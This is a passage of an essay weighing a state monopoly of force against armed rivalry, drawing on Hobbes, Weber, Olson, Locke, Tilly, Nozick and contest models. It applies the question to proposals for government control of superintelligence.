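# Is a state monopoly on the most powerful weapons better than armed rivalry?

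## The claim, and what it compares

A state has a monopoly of force when it successfully claims that only it, or those it licenses, may rightly use violence in its territory. Under armed rivalry, several parties can fight one another and have no common superior. Thomas Hobbes made the best-known case for preferring the monopoly in 1651. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, used the argument to defend government control of the most advanced artificial intelligence. In *The Project* (2024), one essay of his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "the government having the biggest guns was an enormous civilizational achievement". He thought people had fought one another in medieval fashion until then, and afterward took their disagreements to courts and other plural institutions.

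He gave a historical example the same day to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The example was the Landfrieden, public peaces that limited or banned feuds in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German lands. A feud was organised private violence used to pursue a claim or avenge a wrong, often under recognised rules. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, someone from the neighbouring town commits a crime, and the injured town goes to an imperial court instead of starting a battle. Later in the conversation he spoke of a "500-year civilizational achievement", which fits the permanent ban on feuds issued in 1495, and said that the alternative to a government project would overturn it.

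*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure such an effort, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream after years of discussion in Silicon Valley. It also notes that a US government commission on relations with China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

### Four premises

Aschenbrenner put the historical claim in a footnote and a few sentences of conversation, and he did not set it out as a formal argument. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

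1. A monopoly of force ends private war. Once one party in a territory is much stronger than all the others, they stop fighting one another, because it can stop or punish them.
2. The end of private war lets courts and plural institutions work. A judgment settles a dispute only if the loser cannot reopen it by force.
3. Those institutions then restrain the monopolist.
4. The same holds for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. If the government controls it, the institutions that restrain the government's other weapons will restrain this one.

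Historians can check the first two claims against the record of feuding. The claim that institutions restrain the monopolist is harder to check. Aschenbrenner defends it with what he calls a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted institutions that had lasted. He points out that the American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power, but has done neither. He credits the constitution, the courts, and norms such as the refusal of generals to follow illegal orders.

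I think most of the weight rests here, and superior force cannot carry it.

The weaker parties in the first two premises obey because someone is stronger than they are, but nobody is stronger than the monopolist. When Patel remarked that the balance between public and private power had held for hundreds of years, Aschenbrenner replied that it had held because the government had the biggest guns. That explains why companies and citizens obey the government, but not why the government obeys a court. If institutions fail to restrain the monopolist, private war may still end and courts may still settle quarrels between neighbours, but under a tyranny.

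Aschenbrenner himself gives a reason to doubt the step to superintelligence. He warned that the head of an AI company might be able to overthrow the US government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. This would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the people whose cooperation it would once have needed. A president or a general could also replace people with AI, and one of the checks Aschenbrenner lists, the refusal of illegal orders, depends on having people who can refuse.

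He also described his main claim as a forecast that officials will take charge of superintelligence, whether or not that is good. The forecast could come true even if all four premises were false, so evidence that governments are moving in this direction does little to show that they should.

### What Weber's definition covers

The phrase "monopoly of force" goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined the state as a human community that, within a given territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits, so a licensed security guard or a householder lawfully defending herself does not breach the monopoly. A robber does not end it either, as long as the state can usually enforce its claim against robbers.

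Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", which is much weaker than "just". People may accept a ruler's authority out of custom, out of devotion to a leader or because they believe his rule is legal, and Weber added that fear and hope give them strong motives to obey. He also refused to define the state by its purposes, because political associations have taken up almost every task. A dictatorship whose subjects accept it therefore meets his definition as fully as a democracy does. His definition is not enough to show that a monopoly of force is good or that law restrains it.

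The state also does not have to make or own every weapon, but it decides who may hold which ones. Private companies help develop components for American nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner notes, but they may never possess a finished one. The blogger Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026) that an American may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun.

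Weber did care about ownership when he described how the modern state grew. A feudal vassal supplied his own equipment for war and paid for the government of his district with his own money, so his lord depended on his personal loyalty. Princes gradually took these means from private holders, until no official personally owned the money, buildings or "war machines" he controlled. A company that supplies an army with an AI model, and can restrict or withdraw it, resembles the vassal more than the salaried official. This is probably the best reason in Weber to worry about AI companies. It concerns control of the means of force, which is separate from the right to use them.

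Aschenbrenner's "biggest guns" are different again, because the phrase refers to relative strength. An occupying army can have the biggest guns in a country where hardly anyone accepts its authority, and a private group could, in principle, become stronger than a government whose authority nobody disputes. In a stable state, the same institutions usually have both strength and accepted authority, so the two are easy to confuse. Part of the worry about superintelligence is that it might separate them within a few years.

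### Superintelligence and a decisive lead

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Aschenbrenner means AI systems "much smarter than humans". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, means AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and adds that there is no agreed technical threshold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding term for a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

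A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state with superintelligence might still lack this advantage if a rival had an equally capable system. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to automate AI research and then compress a century of technological progress into a few years, so that a lead of only months could decide a war. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

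Private companies build the leading AI systems. On 3 December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, though he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. There is no general agreement that any existing system is superintelligent. Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats it as still ahead and proposes limits on how far it should exceed people (reported on 30 November in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

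Forecasts of its arrival differ widely. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think it could come as soon as 2027. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than such forecasts imply.

### Three comparisons under one phrase

People who praise the state's monopoly on force may be comparing the state with private armed groups, with technology companies or with other states. Evidence about one of these comparisons may not apply to the others.

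The Landfriede belongs to the comparison with private armed groups, such as feuding lords, towns, clans and militias. Hobbes gave the classic account of life without a common power over such parties in *Leviathan*. He counted it as war even on days when nobody fought, because everyone knew that the others were ready to. Nobody could be sure of keeping what they produced, so there was no reason to farm, build or trade. In this setting the parties are already using their weapons, and a monopoly is meant to reduce that violence.

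A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, brought the comparison with technology companies to public attention. The dispute was over limits that Anthropic's contract placed on military use of its models. The administration stopped working with Anthropic, turned to OpenAI and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could have cut it off from essential suppliers. Smith sympathised with Anthropic's people and disliked the administration's methods, but he sided with the state on the principle. He argued that a state can no longer make laws or keep the public safe if a private body can defeat it militarily, so no state can be expected to let such a body emerge.

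AI companies do not have armies or feud with one another. They are already subject to the state's monopoly, and if one of them used a model to attack a city, officials would treat the attack as a crime. Ben Thompson, an analyst whom Noahpinion quotes in support of the state, concedes that current models do not rival the US military, but he worries about an independent power that might emerge later.

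Even if that concern is right, a government could keep companies subordinate through measures such as licences, inspections and limits on what they may build or sell. Weber's definition also leaves room for force that the state permits others to hold. Smith ends by asking why the government does not regulate AI as it regulates weapons. Aschenbrenner goes further and wants a project under a government chain of command, with the companies as partners or contractors. The claim that companies must not be able to defy the state does not by itself imply that the state must direct the building of superintelligence, and the story of the two towns contains no further argument for that.

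A domestic monopoly cannot solve the problem of armed rivalry with other states. Scholars of international relations call the condition among states "anarchy", meaning that they have no common government, not that they are in disorder. Weber used the word differently, for a condition in which no social institution used violence at all. Hobbes saw that sovereigns remain without a common government even after they have ended private war at home. He described them as being in the "posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, and he called this a posture of war. He thought it less miserable than a war of individuals, because sovereigns protect the industry of their subjects.

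A monopoly of force within each country does not end armed rivalry between countries. Suppose ten neighbouring governments each gained a perfect monopoly of force, with no militias, feuds or private armies. There would still be ten armed parties with no common superior. They might even be more dangerous to one another than before, since none would have to spend its strength on enemies at home. The rivalry would end only if one state became able to overpower the others or all ten accepted an authority above them.

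An American government project would likewise settle who commands superintelligence in the United States but leave China and Russia outside its authority. Aschenbrenner wants the project to win a race against authoritarian powers and to enforce limits on the spread of superintelligence elsewhere. He also told Patel that the United States would have to maintain mutually assured destruction with Russia, China and North Korea, a standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Such a standoff is armed rivalry, and it lasts only while nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. The injured town in his example could take its case to an imperial court, but no court has comparable power over Washington and Beijing.

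## The case for a state monopoly of force

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes named three causes of quarrel among people without a common superior. Competition makes them attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

### Fear and the first blow

Distrust matters most to the argument, because it gives people who want nothing from their neighbours a reason to attack them. Hobbes begins with the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Anyone who farms a good piece of land must expect others to join forces to take it. Hobbes wrote that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", by which he meant mastering as many people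 as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. He thought even peaceable people would have to do this, because some men enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and people who only defended themselves against such men would not survive long.

A numerical example, though not Hobbes's own, makes this step easier to follow. Suppose that each of two neighbours gets 10 from peace, 5 from striking first and nothing if the other strikes first. Waiting is better only while the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. Each neighbour knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a rumour that frightens one also gives the other a reason to strike sooner, and they can end up at war although both would have preferred peace. If a ruler punishes whoever strikes first, so that striking yields 1 instead of 5, waiting is better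 until the chance of an attack passes 90 per cent. Both neighbours know about the ruler, so they also have less reason to expect an attack.

A promise not to attack is no substitute for a state monopoly of force. Hobbes's second law of nature tells people to give up their right to use force as they please only if others do too, because anyone who disarmed alone would leave himself open to attack. Michael Munger of Duke University quotes Hobbes's summary in an essay for Econlib: "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". Munger agrees that people need promises they can enforce, but he denies that only a sovereign can enforce them. He thinks new technology, such as smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), has made the state obsolete, though he says he does not know what form the new enforcement will take. A smart contract can release a payment, but it cannot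 stop a neighbour with a gun, which is the kind of threat Hobbes was writing about.

Hobbes's own evidence was thin. He pointed out that people lock their doors at night and their chests by day, even where there are laws and armed officers. This shows that they distrust one another, but not that they would strike first. His other main example, civil war, is better evidence, but it shows what happens when people lose a government, not how they live if they never had one. He conceded that a war of every man against every man had never been general over the whole world. John Locke replied that an absolute ruler could be more dangerous than one's neighbours. Later writers added long-run homicide rates to Hobbes's case.

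### Longer plans and milder manners

Hobbes thought subjects keep the peace because they fear the sovereign. The German sociologist Norbert Elias thought they would come to keep it out of habit over several generations. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), he described how the many lords of medieval western Europe, roughly equal in strength, competed for land. Each winner absorbed a loser's land and used it in the next contest, until a single house controlled the armed force and taxes of a whole kingdom. Elias called this the monopoly mechanism.

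Inside such a kingdom, Elias argued, people needed different habits. A knight who lived by his sword could benefit from a quick temper because people who feared it left him alone. His descendants at the French court depended on the king's favour, and an outburst could ruin them. They learnt to hide their feelings, study other people and think ahead. Peace also let trade and the division of labour grow, so ordinary people came to depend on distant strangers and had to take them into account when making plans. People who don't expect to be attacked soon can plan further ahead, and those plans give them more to lose from a fight. Elias thought that parents passed this self-control on to their children until few people remembered that it began as a response to somebody's power.

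If Elias was right, his theory helps explain how courts can work with so few soldiers, since people who accept a judgment out of habit don't have to be forced to obey it. But he relied heavily on books of manners and on life at court. Such books record how their authors wanted people to behave, and courtiers were a tiny part of the population. Towns, trade and literacy grew in the same centuries, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the monopoly. His theory also explains self-control better in subjects than in rulers, since a king with no armed rivals has less to fear from losing his temper.

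### Why a ruler would bother

A ruler with that much power needs a reason to keep the peace instead of looting the country, and the economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that self-interest can be that reason.

Olson first asked why people do not simply agree to be peaceful. He thought they often do in a band of 50 or 100 people, where each family gets a large share of the benefit and notices when another family stops cooperating. In a society of a million, a person who helps to build a peaceful order bears the whole burden of helping but gets about a millionth of the gain. Olson wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that had obtained order by agreement among its members.

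Olson found his alternative in a book about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the large force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, even though he stole from them continuously, while the bandits robbed people and left. Olson explained this preference by the thieves' incentives. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it, and people who expect to lose everything produce very little. A "stationary bandit" stays, keeps other thieves out and takes part of what people produce every year. He earns more if they have a reason to work and save, so he gains by forbidding the murder of his taxpayers and by providing other public goods that make them richer.

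How much the ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of national income. If he collects a third, he gets back a third of any increase, so he will keep spending until another dollar would raise national income by less than three dollars. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought "predatory state" was a misleading name for his government. But ranchers also slaughter their cattle, so the comparison is less reassuring than Olson seems to have intended.

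The same self-interest leads the ruler to raise taxes until a further increase would discourage so much work that he would collect less. Olson argued that a democratic majority would stop sooner, even if it were just as selfish, because its members also earn a living in the market. Suppose the autocrat's preferred tax rate is one-third, and the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. He gains a dollar from the higher rate but loses a dollar of revenue from the smaller economy, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the national income would also lose a dollar of its own earnings, so it would be better off with a lower tax.

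What subjects gain from a stationary bandit depends on how long he expects to stay. An autocrat who is only trying to get through the next year profits by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, refusing to pay his debts, and printing money. He may promise not to do these things, but no independent judge can hold an autocrat to his promises. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king", and why they often preferred a dynasty to an uncertain succession. He knew of no long, unbroken series of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts. He concluded that people need a government strong enough to last but unable to violate their rights at will if their property and contracts are to be secure over generations.

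Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) also questions whether rulers such as Stalin and Mao acted like profit-maximisers. Olson allowed that autocrats have expensive appetites for armies, prestige and larger domains, but a ruler who maximises revenue to spend on these still wants live and productive taxpayers. His theory is much less useful for explaining a ruler who will accept a poorer country in order to remake it or to destroy the people he suspects.

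### A worked example

Economists often study armed rivalry with a contest model, in which each party divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. The version here is simple and uses hypothetical numbers.

Two equal parties have 100 units of effort each. Party 1 spends F1 on fighting and produces 100 − F1, and party 2 does the same with F2. They fight over their pooled output, which is 200 − F1 − F2, and party 1 gets the share

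p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of fighting, meaning how strongly an advantage in fighting effort increases a party's share of the pool. If party 1 puts twice as much effort into fighting as party 2, it gets 59 per cent of the pool at m = 0.5, 67 per cent at m = 1 and 89 per cent at m = 3.

Each party chooses the effort that gives it the largest income, taking the other's effort as fixed. For party 1, one more unit of fighting raises its share by m × p1(1 − p1)/F1. It also shrinks the pool by one unit, which costs party 1 its share of that unit, p1. Party 1 stops adding effort when the gain equals the cost. Because the parties are equal, they end up with the same effort F and half the pool each, so that

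(m/4F) × (200 − 2F) = 1/2

and therefore F = 100m/(1 + m). Each party keeps 100 − F, which is 100/(1 + m). If neither fought, each could keep 100, but then either of them could take nearly everything with a very small army.

Suppose a ruler now forbids them to fight and taxes their output at a rate t. People work less as the tax rises, and in this example each produces 100(1 − t). The ruler collects 100t(1 − t) from each subject, who keeps 100(1 − t)². The ruler's revenue is highest when t is 50 per cent. A constrained state, one strong enough to enforce law and itself bound by law, elections and organised society, might take 30 per cent.

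| Arrangement | Output per party | What each party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, m = 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| Rivalry, m = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Rivalry, m = 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Ruler who maximises revenue (50% tax) | 50 | 25 |
| Constrained state (30% tax) | 70 | 49 |

A ruler who maximises revenue is worse for his subjects than rivalry at m = 0.5 or m = 1, and no better at m = 3, where output is twice as high as under rivalry but he takes the whole difference. The constrained state does better for them than rivalry once m passes about 1.04. Subjects gain from the monopoly when (1 − t)² is larger than 1/(1 + m), where t is the share the state takes and m is the decisiveness of fighting. The case for monopoly is therefore stronger when fighting is more decisive and the ruler is more restrained. A state that took only 10 per cent would be better for subjects than rivalry whenever m was above about 0.23,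 but a ruler who seized everything they produced would be worse at any value of m.

In the same example, if Olson's majority earned a third of all market income and kept the tax revenue for itself, a tax rate of 25 per cent would maximize its total income, and each taxpayer would have an after-tax income of 56. Elections could therefore restrain a ruling group somewhat even if none of its members cared about anyone else's welfare.

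The example leaves out deaths and burned crops, which would strengthen the case for monopoly, and counts only the effort that people waste on fighting as a loss from rivalry. It also treats taxes as a pure loss to the taxpayer. If the constrained state spent its 21 units on roads and courts worth 21 to the people who paid for them, they would be 70 units better off in all, which beats rivalry even at m = 0.5.

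Other omissions favour the ruler. His army costs nothing, he never kills a subject, and the rivals have no way to make a truce. The missing truce may matter a good deal. In *Designing Political Order*, Abramson, Awad and Kenkel (2025) built a formal model of armed competition and found that wherever a monopoly of force can support a peaceful order, an arrangement with several armed parties can support one too, generally with less spending on arms. The result shows only that such an order is possible, and frightened rivals might still fail to find it. Even so, showing that a monopoly is better than unregulated fighting is not enough to show that it is the best arrangement available.

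### When rivalry lasts

In the worked example, both parties start with 100 units, however badly they did in the past. In reality, losers usually have less to fight with next time. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studied rivalry in which the parties fight over the resources themselves. He called this anarchy and considered it a "spontaneous order". Like scholars of international relations, he did not use the word to mean disorder. His examples include gang wars in Prohibition-era Chicago, California gold miners fighting claim jumpers, and animals defending territory.

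He found that anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (a low enough m) and every party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

A calculation much simpler than his model shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose two lords hold 55 and 45 per cent of the land, both always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and each round of fighting divides the land again by the formula above. At m = 0.5, the stronger lord's share falls to 52.5 per cent after one round and 51.3 after two, so the lords drift back towards equality. At m = 3, the stronger lord's share rises to 65 per cent after one round, 86 after two and more than 99 after three. Elias also thought that kingdoms had formed this way, with small leads growing into monopolies.

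The income condition can end a rivalry even when fighting is less decisive. If each party in the worked example needed 30 units to survive, both could survive rivalry at m = 1, where each keeps 50, but not at m = 3, where each keeps 25.

When either condition fails, Hirshleifer thought anarchy could break down into a formless state he called "amorphy" or give way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy. The row for m = 3 in the table may therefore describe a rivalry that would not last. If fighting is that decisive, people may get a monopolist whether they want one or not, and the open questions are who he will be and what will restrain him. The winner of a war tends to be the side most skilled at war, so there is no particular reason to expect him to settle for a 30 per cent tax. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, which amounts to claiming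 that m will be very high.

Hirshleifer's result seems to depend on treating each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reports that in Hirshleifer's model the mix of fighting and production breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes a value above one. Hausken then allowed for the collective action problem inside each group, where every member would rather leave the fighting to the others. With that change, groups could go on fighting and producing even when decisiveness was high and their members needed large incomes. Higher decisiveness still made the balance easier to upset, but it no longer guaranteed that one party would take over.

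### Control of the army

Olson's stationary bandit is also a single actor. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists North and Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that this hides the hardest part of the problem. No ruler can hold down a country by himself. He needs other powerful people who have their own soldiers, and the theory has to explain why they stop fighting one another.

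The authors start with two specialists in violence. If one disarms first, the other may kill him, so both stay armed. They can still divide the land and agree to respect each other's share. Peace raises what the land yields, and each can see that the other would lose this extra income by attacking, so neither has to trust the other's word. The authors call a society built on such bargains a natural state. Its leading families share out privileges in land, trade, religion and justice, and restrict everyone else's access so that the privileges stay valuable. Force remains dispersed among these families, and war can return when one of them grows stronger and asks for a larger share. By the authors' count, about 175 countries with 85 per cent of the world's population were still natural states when they wrote.

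The other 25 or so countries were "open access orders", where anyone can form a company, a party or another organisation on the same terms. In these countries the state has the monopoly that Weber described. The army and police answer to the political system, and institutions limit what politicians may do with them. A government also needs the support of economic and social groups to stay in office. Because these groups are free to organise, they can remove a government that turns the army against them. Munger, who wants to do without the state's monopoly, similarly describes the check as a contest over which team will run the monopoly.

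North and Wallis list three "doorstep conditions" that bring a natural state within reach of open access:

- Rule of law for elites. Courts make decisions that bind powerful people, and apply the same rules to everyone of the same standing.
- Organisations that outlive their members, in public and private life. The state has to be one of them, because a king who cannot bind his successor cannot make a lasting promise to anyone else.
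- Consolidated control of the military. One organisation commands all the country's forces, under settled conventions about when it may use them.

In the first countries to make the change, control of the military built on the other two conditions, although the authors are not sure that this order is necessary. Powerful families there already had courts and durable organisations to protect them when they gave up their private forces, so the monopoly seems less like the foundation of law than Aschenbrenner's short version suggests. The monopoly still matters, because agreements between families with separate armies are least reliable when violence threatens, and people who know this will make fewer of them.

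A professional army and a civilian government are not enough for consolidated control. On this account, politicians do not control the military if they need its active support to win or keep office, if serving officers sit in the legislature, or if the army chooses its own high command or can buy and sell important economic assets without civilian consent. Generals may decide how to fight, but a separate body has to decide when to fight and how much to spend. In an American example, General Douglas MacArthur sought more independence during the Korean War until President Truman removed him.

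They say that a country whose army comes under one command without the other conditions is "very likely to be a tyranny", and they doubt that a single faction can usually stay in control for long, because the groups it has disarmed have no reason to believe its promises. Their answer is that powerful groups without soldiers must be able to discipline the army by other means, chiefly by controlling the money it needs. They support this with historical examples but say these are not conclusive tests. They also call political control of the military the hardest concept in their book to understand, and admit that logic alone does not show where the power to discipline an army without force comes from.

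## The case that a monopolist is the greater danger

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke based an objection to absolute monarchy on this gap. He named the royalist Robert Filmer as his opponent, but the objection also applies to Hobbes. Locke thought people leave the state of nature, where everyone judges his own case, because they want a common judge to whom both sides of a quarrel can appeal. An absolute prince can judge quarrels between his subjects, but nobody can judge a quarrel between a subject and the prince. Those two therefore remain in the state of nature, and the subject is worse off there than before. He could once decide for himself whether someone had wronged him, and fight back, but the prince forbids him to do either.

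### Locke's lion

In section 93, Locke mocked the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". An absolute ruler does protect his subjects from one another, for the same reason that Olson's rancher protects his cattle. Locke did not deny this, but he took no comfort from it. He thought a man who was violent in the woods would probably be no better on a throne, where learned men would justify what he did and soldiers would silence anyone who objected.

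Hobbes had already answered this kind of complaint in *Leviathan*. He conceded that subjects may suffer under an unlimited ruler, but he thought the worst any government does to its people is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. He also thought, as Olson later did, that a king gains little by ruining his subjects.

Part of this disagreement is about numbers. Suppose feuds kill 5 people in every 1,000 each year. A ruler ends the feuds, but in one year out of 50 he turns on his subjects and kills a tenth of them. He kills an average of 2 in every 1,000 a year, so Hobbes is right. A ruler who kills a third of his subjects in the bad year kills an average of nearly 7, and then Locke is right. The two rulers look alike in the other 49 years, so their subjects can learn little from a long peace about which one they have.

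Averages also leave out what people can do to protect themselves. A careful farmer can deal with foxes one at a time because they hunt separately. Locke wrote later in the *Treatise* that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men is much worse off than a man exposed to that of 100,000 separate individuals. The individuals have no better intentions than the commander, but they will not all attack at once.

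Hobbes thought people could not have a sovereign's protection without the danger that came with it. He argued that anyone with the power to judge the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and somebody would then have to judge him. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the supreme power. Locke wanted to do roughly what Hobbes thought impossible, by giving the power to make laws to an assembly whose members had to live under them. Many countries have since kept the peace for generations under governments of this kind, which is strong evidence that absolute rule and civil war are not the only choices.

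Locke's lion is a poor argument for armed rivalry, because Locke wanted people to give up their private right to punish and hand it to a government under law. His argument shows only that some monopolies of force may be worse than none. Other writers go further and argue that people would do better without any monopolist.

### States as protection rackets

Hobbes and Locke both described a danger that existed before the ruler, but the sociologist Charles Tilly thought that European rulers had created much of the danger themselves. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he distinguished a legitimate protector, who sells protection against a danger he did not create, from a racketeer, who sells protection against a danger of his own making. A gangster who charges a shopkeeper for not burning down the shop is a racketeer. By this definition, a government runs a racket to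 the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own actions. Tilly called war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy".

He divided the work of a state into four activities. War making removes rivals outside the territory, and state making removes rivals inside it. Protection removes the enemies of the ruler's clients, and extraction gets the money and men for the other three. These activities reinforced one another. A king who wanted to fight his neighbour needed money, so he needed tax collectors, and he had to disarm any lord who could turn them away. He could then afford a larger war against a neighbour who had been doing the same. Peasants on each side of the border paid for defence against an army funded by peasants on the other. This process produced modern states without anyone having to plan them.

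Tilly said he did not mean to call every general and statesman a murderer or a thief. He thought subjects had some power over the rulers he compared to racketeers, because those rulers needed their taxes. Where ordinary people resisted hard, rulers conceded rights, representative bodies and courts of appeal. He worried more about newer states that had received their armies from foreign patrons and had never had to bargain with their subjects in this way.

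Tilly's history gives people good reason to be suspicious when a government describes the threats it protects them from, but it is less useful as an argument for armed rivalry. A racketeer who keeps five others away may still be worth paying, however he gained his position. And the danger Tilly's rulers created came largely from competing with other rulers when no higher authority stood over them all. Peasants under a single European king would not have had to pay for defense against rival kings, although that one king might have treated them worse.

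### Competing enforcers

Market anarchists think people should buy protection as they buy insurance, from competing firms or associations that they can leave. If one agency's client accuses another's of theft, the agencies take the dispute to an arbitrator both accept. Anyone may start a new agency or court. Other anarchists dislike this scheme. *The Routledge Handbook of Anarchy and Anarchist Thought* (Chartier and Van Schoelandt, 2022) includes a social anarchist reply that rejects private property and a chapter that contrasts community security forces with the capitalist solution.

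Locke listed three things that people lack in the state of nature: a settled law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a just sentence. In *Market Anarchism as Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Roderick Long argues that states make all three problems worse.

He thinks customers would push the agencies towards a common law wherever they needed one, as they pushed credit card makers towards a common shape. His historical example is the Law Merchant. One country's courts often would not uphold contracts made under another's laws, so traders from different countries set up their own rules and courts, which could punish a trader only by organising a boycott.

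Long argues that Locke's case for a single judge contains a logical mistake. Locke showed that each person should take his disputes to an impartial third party, but it does not follow that everyone should use the same one. In the same way, everyone may like some television programme without there being one programme that everyone likes. A state also judges its own case whenever a citizen has a complaint against it. Long compares this to having IBM's legal division rule on a complaint about its marketing division.

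He says that where governments failed to organise the enforcement of sentences, people have done so privately, and mentions the thief-takers' associations that existed in England before the police. A single enforcer makes it harder for people to defend their rights against it.

Michael Huemer, another philosopher, reaches a similar scheme through ethics. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a villager who catches vandals, locks them in his basement, and then demands payment from his neighbours for the service, threatening to lock up anyone who refuses. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion. Huemer asks what entitles a government to do the same, and finds the usual answers, such as consent and democratic approval, inadequate.

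An obvious objection is that the agencies would fight each other. Long replies that a war would be expensive and the agency's own customers would have to pay for it, so they would leave for a cheaper and more peaceful competitor. But a government can tax people to fund its wars and conscript them to fight, and they can escape only by emigrating. Huemer starts from Hobbes's premise that people are roughly equal in strength but draws the opposite conclusion, that this equality discourages violence. Attacking someone about as strong as oneself means risking one's life, and most people would rather not.

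Long also denies that anyone has to stand above the agencies to make them obey an arbitrator. Under the American constitution, Congress, the president and the Supreme Court can all obstruct one another, and none has final authority over the others. They still settle most of their disputes peacefully, because each has reasons to. If people could cooperate only under a final arbiter, the members of the arbitrating body would need another arbiter over them, and so on. Like North and Wallis, Long points out that even a dictator cannot rule by himself.

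This is a good answer to anyone who thinks order always comes from the top. The comparison with the American government is weaker than it looks, though, because Congress and the Supreme Court don't each have an army. The argument from cost also assumes that an agency has to pay for a war out of its customers' fees, but a successful aggressor can pay for it with what it takes from the losers, as Olson's bandits did. And a boycott that works on a merchant who hopes to keep trading won't work on a conqueror who can seize what he wants.

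### Nozick's dominant agency

Robert Nozick shared the anarchists' strong view of individual rights, but he argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competition between protection agencies would end by itself. He imagined two agencies that reach opposite verdicts in a dispute between their clients and fight over it. If one usually wins, the loser's clients will switch to it. If each wins near its own base, clients will move or switch until there is a border between the two. If they are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree on a common court whose judgments both will enforce. In each case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under one system of enforcement.

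Protection is unlike most things people buy, because the second-best protection agency may be useless against the best one, while the second-best car will still get its owner to work. Customers therefore want the strongest agency, and their fees make it stronger.

Nozick then had to explain how a dominant agency becomes a state. The agency will not let outsiders punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Others may claim the same right to forbid such methods, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce it everywhere. It owes the outsiders compensation for stopping them from enforcing their own rights, and the cheapest way to provide it is to protect them too. The agency then controls the use of force in its area and protects everyone who lives there. Nozick called this a minimal state, and thought it could arise without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights.

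Murray Rothbard, the best-known market anarchist of the time, replied in 1977 that agencies that share an appeals court are still separate agencies. He also pointed out that no actual state had arisen in the way Nozick described, so Nozick's account could not justify any actual state. Long similarly distinguishes a single set of legal standards from a single organisation. He thinks the market is competitive even if all agencies apply the same law, provided new ones can open at any time.

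Another objection, from the economist Tyler Cowen, is that agencies able to cooperate in settling disputes could also cooperate to shut out newcomers. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham answered that the incentives differ. An agency gains by following the common rules for disputes even if nobody forces it to, because clients want judgments that other agencies will honour, whereas an agency in a cartel gains by undercutting the others.

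These replies are fairly convincing when agencies are evenly matched. They are much less convincing if one agency keeps winning, because a cartel that can crush deserters doesn't have to rely on their good will. The right to open a new agency is also worth little if the largest agency can destroy any new one. In the contest model, a newcomer with a tenth of the total fighting effort gets 10 per cent of the pool when m is 1, but only about 0.14 per cent when m is 3.

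### Somalia without a state

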